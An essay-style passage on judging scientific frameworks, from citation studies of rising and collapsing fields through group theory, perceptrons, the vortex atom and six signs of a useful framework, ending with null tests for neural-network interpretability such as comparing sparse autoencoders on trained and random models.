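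In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) used a much larger dataset, 1.45 million arXiv preprints. A single standard curve, with a quick rise and a slow decline, fitted 66 of the 72 fields they analysed. Small teams working across several disciplines wrote the early papers, and citations per paper were highest before the field peaked.

We can't tell from these results which fields survive, because of how Singh and colleagues chose the 72 fields. They began with 175 and kept only those with a single peak at least three years before the data ended. This excluded fields that were still growing or had come back after a decline. They also measured each field's share of all papers, and the total doubled every six years, so a field that doubled its output in twelve years lost half its share. One of their examples of rise and fall is combinatorics,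 a thriving branch of mathematics.

Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, followed 28,504 biomedical subfields and looked for collapses, meaning sudden, extreme drops in citations. They measured how widely a subfield had spread by how far the people citing it were from the people working in it, based on who had collaborated with whom. By age 20, about 9% of the most widely spread tenth of subfields had collapsed, compared with about 22% of the least widely spread tenth. Subfields that collapsed had usually been getting more citations than expected beforehand, partly because a subfield needs many citations before it can lose many.

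Kang and colleagues contrast two papers. A 2002 paper from Piero Anversa's group, on stem cells that were supposed to repair the heart, received 55% of its citations within five years, and the researchers citing it did not become measurably more distant from the group over time. Others could not replicate the group's experiments, and its institutions later asked journals to retract more than 30 papers. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12% of its citations in its first five years. Increasingly distant groups then cited it, and the work led to a Nobel Prize.

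Wide uptake modestly predicts that a subfield will survive, but rapid early growth by itself hardly does. Even in the least widely spread group, more than three quarters of subfields had avoided a collapse by age 20. Funding is also slow to follow opinion, since more than 80% of the collapsed subfields kept receiving new grants.

The spread of a new idea seems to depend less on who promotes it than on how consistently researchers use it. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) traced nearly 60,000 new scientific terms through 38 million papers. Terms appeared in about 53% more papers for each standard deviation increase in how consistently researchers used them alongside the same established concepts from year to year. A one standard deviation increase in the prominence of the researchers using a term was associated with only about 5% more papers. These are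 correlations, and a term's use may become consistent because the term is already spreading.

### The group plague

Citations measure attention, and a field can lose interest in an idea that is right. In the late 1920s Eugene Wigner, Hermann Weyl and others brought group theory into quantum mechanics. An atom's energy stays the same if we rotate the atom or swap two of its electrons. Representation theory lists the ways sets of states can change under such operations, so physicists can use it to sort the atom's energy levels into families before solving any equations.

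Many physicists hated it and called it the *Gruppenpest*, the group plague. The American physicist John Slater later recalled that the papers were incomprehensible to people like him and had negligible practical consequences, but that everyone felt they had to learn the method to stay in the mainstream. This is a fair description of a bandwagon. In 1929 Slater showed how to do without it. For two electrons in states a and b, including their spins, he wrote

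ψ = a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2),

which changes sign when the electrons swap places, as quantum mechanics requires, and vanishes if both are in the same state. Determinants extend this to any number of electrons. Colleagues told him he had slain the *Gruppenpest*, and he thought nothing else he did was so popular. Edward Condon and George Shortley's standard 1935 textbook on atomic spectra also avoided group theory, so a generation of students could learn the subject without it.

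Slater was right that physicists didn't need group theory for the spectra of simple atoms, because determinants gave the same answers with mathematics they already knew. But for more complicated atoms the calculations became very long, and in the 1940s Giulio Racah used group theory to shorten them.

Physicists then found a use for group theory in particle physics that had no simple substitute. By 1962 they knew of nine short-lived particles that fitted a symmetry pattern with ten places. The particles' masses rose in nearly equal steps, from about 1,232 to 1,385 to 1,530 MeV, so Murray Gell-Mann predicted a tenth particle at about 1,680 MeV. Experimenters at Brookhaven found it in 1964, at about 1,672 MeV. Wigner had already written in 1959 that younger physicists could not understand the earlier reluctance to use group theory.

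### Neural networks after 1969

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, which learned to sort patterns by adjusting the weights of a unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons could not do some simple tasks.

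The best-known example is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The unit must also output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b ≤ 0, and when both are 1, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. These add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first sum, so no weights work.

A second layer solves the problem. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers helped, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they guessed that the extension would be sterile. Many readers treated this guess as if it had been proved. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who later interviewed many of the participants, found that researchers had known about the limits of single layers before the book appeared. Like the 1977 attack on catastrophe theory, the book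 probably mattered most to people outside the field, who could now cite it.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a way of calculating how each weight in every layer affects the error, could train networks to do useful things. Others had worked out versions of it earlier. By 1988, students could buy a handbook that came with the programs on floppy disks.

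Interest in neural networks fell again in the late 1990s, when many researchers preferred methods with tidier theory, even though networks from Bell Labs were by then reading a substantial share of American cheques. Most of the remaining doubters in computer vision changed their minds after a 2012 photo-recognition contest, in which a neural network had an error rate of 15.3% and the best competing method had 26.2%. By then researchers had far more data and much faster processors than Rosenblatt had, so the critics of 1969 may have been right that the approach would not succeed soon.

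### Knots in the ether

Fields also make the opposite mistake. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, the invisible fluid that physicists believed filled space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that a vortex in a frictionless fluid lasts for ever, and that a knotted one stays knotted. This seemed to explain why atoms are permanent and why there are different elements, since each could be a different knot. The rings' vibrations might account for the colours of light each element emits.

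The historian Helge Kragh, who called the vortex theory of the atom a "Victorian theory of everything", counted about 25 scientists, most of them British, who wrote some 60 papers on it. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because it left nothing to adjust. Once the fluid was moving, its laws fixed every property of the atom. He also warned that the mathematical difficulties were enormous.

Nobody used the vortex theory of atoms to derive the spectrum of a single element. The theory also had trouble with heat, because a vortex ring that gains energy gets larger and moves more slowly, whereas the molecules of a heated gas move faster. It also could not explain gravity. Thomson tried for years to prove that a ring was stable and eventually concluded that it was not. In Kragh's account, no decisive experiment refuted the theory, and physicists gradually lost interest from about 1890. As late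 as 1903, Albert Michelson was tempted to say that the idea that everything is motion in the ether "ought to be true even if it is not".

The mathematics developed for the vortex atom outlasted the theory. William Thomson's friend Peter Guthrie Tait began classifying knots to list the possible atoms, and his tables helped found knot theory. J. J. Thomson calculated how many vortices could circle one another stably, and reused the idea after 1897 for arrangements of electrons.

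### How much is a field's opinion worth?

In these cases physicists and computer scientists judged well the uses they had tried, but misjudged uses that nobody had tried yet. Slater's readers really could calculate spectra without group theory, and single-layer perceptrons were limited. Admirers of the vortex atom had even less evidence, because they had no calculated number to compare with a measured one. Someone who hears that "the field" accepts or rejects a framework should ask which use people have in mind and what happened when they tried it.

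Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their views independently. Suppose a framework has an even chance of working for some purpose, and a laboratory's verdict is right 70% of the time. If three laboratories test it independently and all approve, the odds in its favour are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1. If the second and third trust the first instead of testing it themselves, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as after one approval.

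Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that real fields drift towards the second situation. As researchers share data, methods and collaborators, they trust one another more, but their agreement provides less evidence. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, observed part of this in eight fields. As each field matured, small separate groups of co-authors merged into one large network.

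A field's size can also make its opinions harder to change. Chu and Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations and found that the set of papers central to a field changes less when more papers come out each year. Outsiders could check a field's judgments independently, but they may be doing so less often. Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) presents evidence that new ideas now spread less beyond their home fields than four decades ago, especially when the language is technical.

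Published criticism doesn't always reach the people who need it. Landauer describes how engineers in the 1960s proposed computers that would use light to switch light, found serious flaws, and explained them in print. In the 1980s others revived the idea with great publicity, and it failed for much the same reasons.

### What famous failures leave out

Counting cases like these is a poor way to estimate how often fields are wrong. People remember group theory and neural networks as victims of prejudice because both eventually succeeded. Hardly anyone tells stories about rejected ideas that stayed useless, so a list of famous rejections makes rejection look like a sign that an idea is good.

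Lists of fads, such as Horgan's four C's, have a similar fault because they include only famous failures. Suppose 20 out of 100 frameworks get a lot of publicity, and half of the publicised ones and half of the others fail. That makes 10 famous failures and 40 obscure ones. A historian who studies only the famous ones will find that publicity preceded every failure, even though in this example it had no effect on the failure rate. Looking at publicised frameworks that lasted would reveal the mistake. Information theory is one, and its bandwagon was large enough to worry Shannon. Such successes are easy to miss because people stop thinking of them as frameworks once they are standard in textbooks.

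Larger samples don't automatically solve this. Kang and colleagues built each of their 28,504 subfields around a paper by an elite scientist, so their sample leaves out ideas that no elite scientist worked on. Citations to a framework can also collapse without the framework being wrong. To estimate how often fields are wrong, someone would have to list every framework proposed in, say, 1970, before anyone knew which would last, and follow them all. Frickel told Muehlhauser in 2014 that he wanted to track intellectual movements over several decades in roughly this way, but had not yet worked out how to identify them systematically.

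## Which signs separated the uses that paid off from those that did not?

Zeeman's model of Gartree prison and Berry's calculation of the light behind a water drop relied on the same theorem, but Zeeman's model failed and Berry's calculation succeeded. The theorem alone can't explain the difference, and neither can anything else the two uses shared, such as the theorem's elegance, the number of fields its promoters hoped to cover, or the fame of the man who stated it.

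Elegance is a poor guide for another reason. Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, argued that mathematicians invent most advanced concepts, such as complex numbers, for their beauty and for the clever arguments they allow. He thought it close to a miracle that physicists can describe nature so accurately with these concepts, but he also pointed out that physicists use only a fraction of them. The unused ones are presumably just as beautiful, so we can't use beauty to predict which ones will be useful.

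Broad scope was no better as a sign of success. Ashby wanted cybernetics to cover all possible machines, but Shannon's narrower theory, which leaves out the meaning of messages, lasted. Famous supporters were not a reliable sign either. Kelvin and Maxwell admired the vortex atom, which failed, while Wigner and Weyl promoted group theory, which lasted. Shannon wrote an editorial discouraging people from applying his own theory too freely.

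### Six signs

Other features did differ between the successful uses and the failures:

1. Someone can check the framework's assumptions in the target system, and they hold.
2. The framework gives a number, bound or construction that could have turned out wrong.
3. The finding disappears in null data, which keep the ordinary properties of the real data but lack the structure being claimed.
4. The framework does better than the simplest rival.
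5. Researchers can estimate its quantities with the data and computers they have.
6. People who had the problem before the framework came along adopt it and keep using it.

Catastrophe theory shows why a framework's assumptions matter. In optics, Fermat's principle supplies the potential that Thom's theorem requires, but nobody had identified a quantity that a prison minimises. The prison model also depended on a level of tension that nobody could properly measure. The search for chaos shows why a null test matters, because filtered noise could produce the same small dimension as the ice-age climate data. Slater's determinants show why a framework should be compared with its simplest rival, since they gave the spectra of simple atoms without group theory. Shannon's theory addressed a problem that telephone engineers had faced long before his theorem, noise on their lines, and they still use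 it.

Wigner's account of quantum mechanics describes a result that could have been wrong. Pauli used the new matrix version of the theory to calculate hydrogen's energy levels correctly, but this was only mildly impressive because Heisenberg had partly based his original rules on an older theory of hydrogen. Those rules also assumed that electrons move in regular, repeating ways, so they didn't apply to the two electrons in helium, which don't. The matrix theory still gave helium's lowest energy correctly, and by 1960 the calculated and measured values agreed to within one part in ten million. Pascual Jordan, one of the theory's founders, told Wigner that a wrong answer for helium would have left them helpless, at least for a time, because the mathematics had no room for adjustment.

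### Checking the assumptions

Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, defends the first sign in detail. He uses the term "formal template" for a piece of mathematics that can move between fields. On his account, a template's empirical content comes entirely from the mapping, which specifies what each symbol stands for in the new field. Researchers are justified in moving the template only if the assumptions behind it are true there.

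One of his examples is a network that grows by preferential attachment, where nodes that already have many links attract more. A new node links to an existing node i with probability

kᵢ / Σkⱼ,

where kᵢ is the number of links that node i already has, and the sum runs over all the nodes. If three nodes have 6, 3 and 1 links, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. After many steps a few nodes have enormous numbers of links, and the numbers follow a power law.

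As with Bak's sandpile, a power law isn't enough to identify its cause, so it is better to check directly for preferential attachment. Sidney Redner did this in 2005 for more than a million citations in *Physical Review*, and found that papers attracted new citations in proportion to the number they already had, up to about a hundred. Humphreys knew of no conclusive evidence that the World Wide Web, the most famous example, grew this way. Even finding the power law can be difficult. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, point out that researchers usually see only part of a network, and that part may not have the same pattern as the whole.

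An analogy can still suggest where to look. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin noticed a resemblance between business cycles and the equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had used for predators and prey,

dx/dt = (a − by)x and dy/dt = (−c + dx)y.

In the predator-prey model, prey multiply until predators become numerous enough to reduce them, and the predators then starve until the prey recover. In Goodwin's version, employment is the prey and labour's share of national income is the predator. High employment raises wages, which cuts profits and investment, so employment falls. Goodwin derived equations of the same form from assumptions about wages and investment, rather than just renaming the variables. Economists can therefore check those assumptions, which may turn out to be false.

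### When false assumptions do no harm

Some successful theories make assumptions that are plainly false. The free-electron theory of metals, which troubled Wigner, largely ignores the forces between electrons. Yet it describes most properties of metals and insulators very well, and explains why an insulator's resistance can be 10²⁶ times a metal's. Physicists now explain much of this success with Lev Landau's work of the 1950s, which showed that electrons can repel one another strongly and still behave, at low energies, almost as if they were independent.

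The Ising model is an even clearer case, because it has worked well in one field and poorly in another. Ernst Ising's 1925 paper used it to describe a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down. Neighbouring arrows tend to line up, while heat disrupts their alignment. On a two- or three-dimensional grid, most of the arrows point the same way below a critical temperature, and above it they have no overall direction.

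*Model templates within and between disciplines* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) compares the results of applying this model to other subjects. Physicists can apply it to a fluid by letting an "up" arrow mean that a small region holds a molecule and a "down" arrow mean that the region is empty. The model then predicts that, near the critical temperature, the density difference between liquid and gas is proportional to the distance from that temperature raised to the power 0.326. This agrees with the measured exponent of about one third, whereas the cusp wrongly predicted one half.

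Physicists also know why such a crude model works. In a method called the renormalization group, they replace each block of neighbouring arrows with a single average arrow, shrink the picture to restore the original spacing, and repeat. Most of the details matter less and less with each round. Very different systems can reach the same limiting description, in which case they behave alike near their critical points. Physicists can therefore explain which details a model doesn't need to get right.

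Dietrich Stauffer and Sorin Solomon applied the Ising model to segregated cities. The arrows represented residents from two ethnic groups, and temperature represented tolerance. In the model, the groups separate completely below a critical tolerance. Stauffer and Solomon suggested that small changes, such as new sports centres or integrated schools, could abruptly mix a divided city. But no argument shows which details of people's lives the model can leave out, and it isn't clear what in a city corresponds to the quantities physicists measure in a magnet. Knuuttila and Loettgers conclude that the model merely reproduced the herding that its makers had assumed. They also cite a reviewer of the field who found that its modellers tend to treat results as interesting when they match folk psychology, which is nearly the opposite of seeking results that could be wrong.

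The first sign should therefore be that the assumptions hold, or that someone has shown why the false ones don't matter. Feigenbaum's constant meets the second condition. Feigenbaum found it in equations with a single variable, while a heated liquid has a vast number of variables. But in 1981 Pierre Collet, Jean-Pierre Eckmann and Hans Koch proved that the same constant can appear in systems with many variables.

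People can also make a framework's assumptions true by building the system it describes. Wigner noted that physicists' predictions are most spectacular for machines, because the builder knows everything relevant about them. *Magnets, spins, and neurons* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2014) describes how John Hopfield turned a relative of the Ising model into a network that stores memories as low-energy states. His energy formula requires any two units to influence each other equally. This is easy to arrange in an artificial network, but real neurons generally don't meet the requirement, so the mathematics is better justified as a design than as a description of the brain.

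### The cases against the signs

In this table, a dash means the sign doesn't apply, and "harmless" means an assumption is false but someone has shown why that doesn't matter.

| Use | Assumptions hold | Could have been wrong | Passes null test | Beats simplest rival | Can be estimated | Kept in use | Paid off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe theory: caustics | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
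| Catastrophe theory: Gartree prison | no | no | not tried | no | no | no | no |
| Catastrophe theory: stem cells | partly | yes | – | unclear | yes | too early | so far |
| Feedback theory: the pupil | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ashby's law: companies | not checked | no | – | no | no | yes | no clear case |
| Information theory: codes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Information theory: reaction times | no | yes | – | no | yes | mostly no | no |
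| Chaos theory: heated mercury | harmless | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chaos theory: ice ages | no | barely | no | no | no | no | no |
| Group theory: simple atoms | yes | yes | – | no | yes | not at first | little |
| Group theory: the tenth particle | roughly | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ising model: fluids | harmless | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ising model: segregated cities | not checked | no | not tried | partly | no | a little | little |

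Some management theorists still use Ashby's law, although it is hard to find a company that it has helped to predict or improve anything. Lasting use is therefore good evidence of a framework's value only when people would lose a result by giving the framework up. For example, an engineer who gave up Shannon's theory would no longer know how far a code is from the best possible one.

The work on reaction times fits this pattern poorly for a different reason. It gave psychologists testable predictions, but those predictions failed. Testability therefore doesn't guarantee that a framework will succeed.

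The null test applies to the fewest cases. It is essential when a flexible method extracts a pattern from data, because such a method may find the pattern in any data. Theiler's surrogates could account for the signal from one EEG electrode but not for the convection in a superfluid, and the size of the dimension alone would not have distinguished the two. For a newly discovered particle or a photograph of a caustic, comparing the prediction with the observation serves the same purpose.

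Researchers may also have to repeat the comparison with the simplest alternative when the problem changes, since Slater's determinants worked better than group theory only for simple atoms.

### Which signs come early?

Lasting use takes decades to observe and is almost what we mean by success, so it can hardly predict success. It is more useful for checking the other five signs afterwards.

A sceptic could have checked for most of those five signs almost immediately. Asking what a prison minimises takes no equipment. Grassberger cast doubt on the climate attractor within two years. Comparing a forecast with the simplest available rule usually takes an afternoon. Testing a risky prediction can take longer, because someone may have to build the experiment.

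Whether researchers can estimate a quantity also depends on when they try. Knuuttila and Loettgers note that the predator–prey equations became a widely used tool only when computers could solve them, about half a century after Lotka and Volterra. Gallager's codes had a similar wait. A framework that fails only on this sign may therefore be worth returning to later. The prison example is different, because faster computers would not have helped anyone work out what a prison minimises.

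### Kuhn and Lakatos

Philosophers of science have proposed other criteria, mostly for choosing between theories of the same phenomena. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The catastrophe models of the 1970s would have done well on scope and simplicity, and also on fruitfulness if we measure it by the number of papers. They did badly on accuracy, which Kuhn considered the closest to decisive of the five.

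Kuhn also thought that scientists could reasonably disagree about how to apply these criteria. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was simpler in that it needed fewer circles to explain roughly how planets move, but calculating a planet's position took just as much work. The "simplest rival" is ambiguous in the same way. Physicists with Slater's training found determinants simple, but a mathematician might have found group theory simpler. It is probably sensible to judge simplicity by what the people who have the problem find simple.

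*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects that calling such criteria "values", as Kuhn did, suggests that scientists are free to choose them. The signs leave less room for choice. Scientists may disagree about how much a null test should count, but they can check whether the surrogates give the same dimension as the data.

*Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk (Lakatos, 1973), comes closer to identifying the signs. Lakatos judged research programmes, long series of theories built around a common core, by whether they predicted surprising new facts. He called a programme degenerating if scientists only adjusted its theories to fit known facts. His best example is Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, although Lakatos says Halley predicted it to the minute, when Halley named only the year.

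This is essentially the second sign, but it needs to be combined with the null test. The claim that four variables governed the ice-age climate was new and very surprising, and the method that produced it also seemed to confirm it.

Lakatos also warned against quick verdicts, since a programme may take decades to get going, as neural networks did. But he set no time limit, so the defenders of any failed framework can ask for more time. Patience is easier to justify when researchers can measure their progress, as coding researchers could by comparing their codes with Shannon's limit.

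### Is understanding enough?

Thom would have rejected most of these signs. In *To Predict is not to Explain* (Thom, 2010), a set of interviews first published in French in 1991, he again conceded that his critics were right about prediction, but he thought they were judging the theory by the wrong standard. He saw the theory as a way to interpret situations too complicated to analyse piece by piece, and he distinguished understanding from being able to act. A man who climbs onto his roof to watch a flood understands what is happening but can do nothing about it.

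Thom hoped for something like a mathematics of analogy. He used Aristotle's example that evening is to the day as old age is to life. Evening and old age are each the last part of an interval, and Thom thought this simple shared geometry made the analogy as convincing as arithmetic. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, goes further and presents the theory as the start of a more theoretical kind of science, aimed more at understanding reality than at changing it.

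Explanation can be enough to make a theory worth keeping. Biologists can't use evolutionary theory to predict which species will exist in a million years, but they wouldn't give it up for that reason. The theory does rule things out, though, and biologists can sometimes use it to make predictions. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly a foot long and concluded that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar must live there. Entomologists described the moth in 1903.

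Thom's flood example doesn't really separate understanding from prediction either. The man on the roof can't stop the water, but if he understands how it moves, he can predict which of his neighbours' houses will flood next. Astronomers likewise predict eclipses accurately but can't influence them.

A classification can also be proved wrong, and this is the strongest part of Thom's case. His theorem allows only three kinds of singular point in a stationary caustic, so a fourth kind that survived small disturbances would have refuted its use in optics. Thom seems not to have appreciated how well his theorem had done in optics. In the same interviews, given more than ten years after Berry's group published their photographs, he says that the theory has little to offer physics and that he knows of no numerical model based on it that produced anything interesting.

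A model can seem to make a situation clear even when it has no testable consequences. That feeling of clarity is weak evidence for the model, because some of the best physicists of the nineteenth century had it about the vortex atom, which turned out to be wrong. Such a model can still be a source of ideas, as Waddington's and Thom's landscapes were for the stem-cell model. That possibility justifies letting a few people keep working on an unproven framework, but it gives others little reason to believe what the framework seems to explain.

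### How far to trust the signs

The table has only thirteen rows, most of them famous cases. Whoever fills it in already knows how each case turned out, which makes it easy to mark a failure harshly. Another reader could reasonably mark stem cells and segregated cities, in particular, differently.

The signs also tend to occur together. Someone who can measure and change a system can usually also check assumptions, estimate quantities and test risky predictions, so the six signs amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. Most of the successes come from physics and engineering, so the signs might only detect physics. The pupil, the stem cells and Costantino's flour beetles count against this because they are successes outside physics, and so do the vortex atom and the cusp model of boiling, which were physics and failed. But these are few cases, and a fairer test would be to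 record which signs are present in frameworks still in dispute, then wait to see which frameworks succeed.

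## Do lessons from physics and biology carry over to neural networks?

Researchers who study neural networks have advantages that Zeeman lacked when he worked from one year of records from one prison. They can record every weight and activation exactly. They can run the same input again and get the same result, or change any number inside the network and see what happens. They can train a second network from a different random start to find out whether a structure in the first arose by chance. They can also build an untrained network with the same architecture for comparison, whereas biologists cannot make a brain that has learned nothing.

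Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers start with the equations and run experiments to find out what they mean, whereas physicists observe something and look for equations that describe it. They compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move any atom at will, but still can't explain the weather. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is more optimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and argues that networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

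Potts is right about access, but people built the training process rather than the algorithm it produced. Access is also worse for the largest models. Anyone can retrain a small network from a new random start, but few organisations could afford to retrain a leading language model just to test an idea, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish their weights.

### What makes networks harder

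Interpretability researchers have not agreed on basic units the way chemists have agreed on the elements, since single neurons turned out to be poor units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers have to posit features and then look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a long list of candidate features:

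x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a feature's direction in activation space, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. The list of z's is often 32 or more times as long as the activation, but nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Researchers hope the few features with nonzero z's correspond to concepts.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network and the same data, changing only their random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 candidate features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. If two chemists analysed the same rock and agreed on only 30% of its elements, they would suspect their instruments. Each autoencoder may have found a different part of a much larger set of real features, but researchers still couldn't treat any one autoencoder's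 features as the network's units.

Neural networks also keep changing, whereas mercury still behaves as it did when Libchaber heated it in 1982. Language models, for example, have already moved from ReLU to smoother activation functions. In the forum post *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, the mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn worries that careful proofs take so long that engineering practice moves on before the theory is ready. Mathematicians may end up only adding rigour to what engineers have already noticed.

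Becker-Kahn hopes for something more like algebraic topology. Its founders did a lot of tedious work, such as defining the boundary of a triangle in a way that respects the order of its corners, before they had tools for studying shapes that nobody can picture. Another model is the mathematics of symmetry in physics, which became powerful partly because pure mathematicians had developed it for their own reasons. But Becker-Kahn admits that nature, which physics describes, may suit mathematics in a way that a trained network doesn't.

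Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a partial answer. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting point doesn't need a table of its positions. Training data come from a world full of such regularities, so a network that predicts new data well must have learned some of them. It should therefore be possible to describe part of what the network does more briefly than by listing its weights. This argument doesn't show that people could understand the description, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they could, and think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless otherwise.

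This argument applies to only some of what a network learns. A language model also has to learn the capitals of countries and the spelling of irregular verbs, which no short rule predicts. Becker-Kahn remarks that mathematicians can't say something useful about every subject, and tend to find the questions that suit their methods. For neural networks, those questions may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

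### Comparing a network with a random copy

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. A scan covers tens of thousands of spots, and testing 60,000 of them at a threshold of one in a thousand gives about 60 false alarms. The analysis found active spots in the salmon because it did not correct for the number of tests.

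*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks, where a method finds an explanation in a network with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests often doesn't remove these findings. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so a method can find real information there that has nothing to do with learning. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network with random ones as well as with chance, much as Theiler's group compared real records with surrogates.

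They first choose a test statistic T, a number that measures how well the explanation fits. If the explanation is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, T could be its accuracy on new examples. They then make B null networks, repeat the whole analysis on each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 null networks do at least as well as the real one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Twenty null networks are enough to get p below the usual 0.05 threshold if none of them does as well as the real one, because p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

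Researchers can make null networks in several ways, and each one rules out a different explanation of the result.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation ruled out if the real network scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | The input and architecture produce the structure without any learning |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned vectors for each token | The structure was already in the token vectors |
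| One block random | The rest of the trained network | The structure arises without that block |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles | Any choice of axes would give the same result |
| Partly trained network | The architecture and some of the learning | The structure was already there at that stage of training |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The probe is flexible enough to fit any labels |

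A test with the wrong null model is worthless. For example, rotating the activations can test a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes them together, but it can't test a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three such tests. The first used a probe to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but it didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. The probe used the average activation over each text, which in a random network is roughly a record of which words appeared, and words like "awful" show whether a review is positive. The gap between BERT and the random copies widened in the later layers, so a larger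 study might find a significant difference.

The second test looked for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, but by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers also contain this information, but a probe can get much of it from the token vectors alone.

The third test revisited Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's well-known finding that researchers can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small model, a probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates using the token vectors alone. When those vectors passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network, but the improvement was small in absolute terms. The model has learned roughly where places are, since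 its token vectors come from training, but most of the map is already in those vectors before any layer computes anything.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The most widely discussed null test concerned sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of each model, including its state before training. The autoencoders had 64 times as many candidate features as the activation had coordinates, with 32 active at a time.

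For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. The feature's score measured how well the language model could then use the explanation to tell correctly marked passages from wrongly marked ones. Features from trained and random networks got similar scores across model sizes and layers. Scores were much lower only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

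The control helps to explain the result. In a random network, the word "papers" still has the same vector every time, so a feature can respond to it, and "the word *papers*" is an easy explanation to check. Such features can also survive many layers. If an activation is the sum of two directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂),

which is again the sum of two directions. The nonlinear steps between the matrices complicate this, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can make activations look even sparser.

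They also found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones, the entropy of each feature's activity across different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In random networks the entropy stayed low, while in trained networks it rose in later layers. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain, as we would expect of features that represent abstract concepts.

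Other researchers mostly accepted the experiment but disputed what it meant. In a LessWrong thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, commenters attributed the result to the scoring, which rewards single-word features because they are the easiest to explain. They also noted that Anthropic had trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Its researchers found many single-word features and others they could not make sense of, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone does. One commenter was less reassuring, saying it was unsurprising that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

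Heap and colleagues first suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. In their revised version, presented at ICLR 2026, they claim only that high average scores do not prove that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. I think the narrower claim is clearly right, and it still undermines any paper that relied on those scores.

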